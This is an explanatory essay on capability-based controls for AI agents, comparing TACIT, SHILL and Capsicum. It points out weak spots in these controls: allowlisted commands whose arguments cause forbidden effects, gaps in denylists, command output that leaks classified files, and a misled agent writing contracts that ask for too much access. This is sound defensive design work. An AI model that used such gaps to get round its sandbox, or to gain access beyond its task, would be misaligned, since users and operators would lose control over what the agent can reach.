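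Strict policies can prevent an agent from completing tasks even when it writes code in an established language. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a Haskell system, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. Many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would allow, so an agent could not complete them under such a policy even with a better type system.

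### Commands outside the type system

TACIT's guarantee covers only Scala code. A program can request permission to run certain commands and then start one with a list of arguments, but the command runs as an ordinary process, and the compiler cannot check what it does. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that for external commands, the guarantee "degrades to that of the underlying allowlist".

An allowlist of program names is a weak fallback because allowed programs can still have forbidden effects through their arguments, as Li's tests of approval gates showed. TACIT's strict mode also blocks common file commands, but it does this with a denylist, which is likely to have the kind of gaps that Chen and Lin found.

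The wrapper does not protect classified files from these commands either. A process running under the user's account can normally open a private file by name, and TACIT returns the command's output to the program as plain text. One unsuitable allowlist entry could therefore undo the protection that worked in all 131 trials.

Choosing which commands to allow is difficult. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and give sbt, a Scala build tool, as an example. But sbt runs the project's own build instructions and tests, so allowing it carries the same risk as allowing the Python test runner discussed earlier. They also recommend a sandbox where security is critical, and a coding agent would need one.

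The limit matters much less for an agent that never starts other programs. A customer-service agent can do all its work through typed tools, as in τ²-bench, so its operator can deny it permission to run commands.

### SHILL: a sandbox made from capabilities

A decade before TACIT, *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) extended capabilities to the programs that a script starts. SHILL is a scripting language for the FreeBSD operating system. Its ordinary scripts have no ambient authority and receive capabilities as arguments. A separate kind of script has the user's full authority, but can only create capabilities and pass them to ordinary scripts.

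Every script comes with a contract that lists the capabilities it needs and how it may use them. One of the team's examples is a script that grades a student's programming homework. Its contract permits the following:

- reading the student's submission and the directory of tests
- creating subdirectories in a working directory and using them freely
- writing to a log of grades
- running the compiler, using a bundle of capabilities that SHILL calls a wallet

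SHILL places a proxy in front of each capability. The proxy forwards the operations that the contract permits and stops the script if it attempts any other operation, so the contract attenuates the capabilities that the user supplied.

When a script starts another program, SHILL creates a sandbox from the capabilities that the script passes to that program. If the contract allows only reading a file, the program can only read it too. The grading script can therefore compile and run uninspected student code without letting it read another student's homework, alter the tests or use the network. Each submission gets its own sandbox, which would be tedious and error-prone to set up by hand.

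SHILL can handle the case that TACIT can't handle because its protection doesn't depend on knowing what the other program will do. That protection does depend on the operating system's kernel and SHILL's own software being free of exploitable flaws. SHILL's sandbox controls which resources a program can use but not how data moves between them, so a program with access to both a private file and a network connection could still leak the file.

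The two designs could complement each other. TACIT could give a command only the files whose capabilities the program holds, run it in a matching sandbox, and wrap its output if any of those files were classified. Odersky and colleagues see promise in describing sandbox access in types, but TACIT does not yet do this.

### Capsicum and the limits of adoption

Capsicum adds capabilities to the operating system itself. Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented it in *Capsicum* in 2010 as an extension of Unix for FreeBSD. A process that enters capability mode loses access to global namespaces such as file paths, according to Help Net Security's *Capsicum*. It then has to work through file descriptors, each of which can carry its own detailed list of permitted operations. This would make the second arrangement in the earlier word-counter example secure, because a program that received one open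 file could no longer open others by name.

Watson and colleagues adapted several FreeBSD utilities and Google's Chromium browser to use Capsicum. Programs that use it can run alongside programs that don't, which *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) describes as much easier than rewriting everything for a pure capability system.

Someone has to change each program so that it obtains what it needs before it enters capability mode. That is practical for a browser whose developers want the protection, but much less so for the hundreds of programs an agent might start from a shell, most of which expect to open files by name. Moore and colleagues wrote that security tools in general saw limited use partly because they were either too coarse or required large changes to existing software.

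SHILL leaves the programs unchanged, but people have to rewrite their scripts in a new language and list everything each program needs to run. For example, a small tool that reports on an image file needs capabilities for two software libraries as well as for the image. Moore and colleagues say such lists are often quite large. Wallets make them easier to manage. SHILL also can't serve as an interactive shell, so people still need another shell for everyday commands.

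Capsicum and SHILL were both developed on FreeBSD, while Linux has different mechanisms. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) compares Capsicum with one of them, seccomp. A Linux version of SHILL was only an idea in 2014, according to Computerworld, and the project's page, *Scripting with Least Privilege*, lists only FreeBSD.

Agents remove one of these obstacles, because a model writes a new script for each task anyway, and TACIT's results suggest that it can do so in an unfamiliar capability language with few failed attempts. The contracts are harder to automate, because a misled agent could request too much access in one. SHILL's design relies on the user reading each contract before handing over any capabilities. If an agent wrote a new contract for every script, users would soon face the same approval fatigue that makes them careless about approving shell commands.
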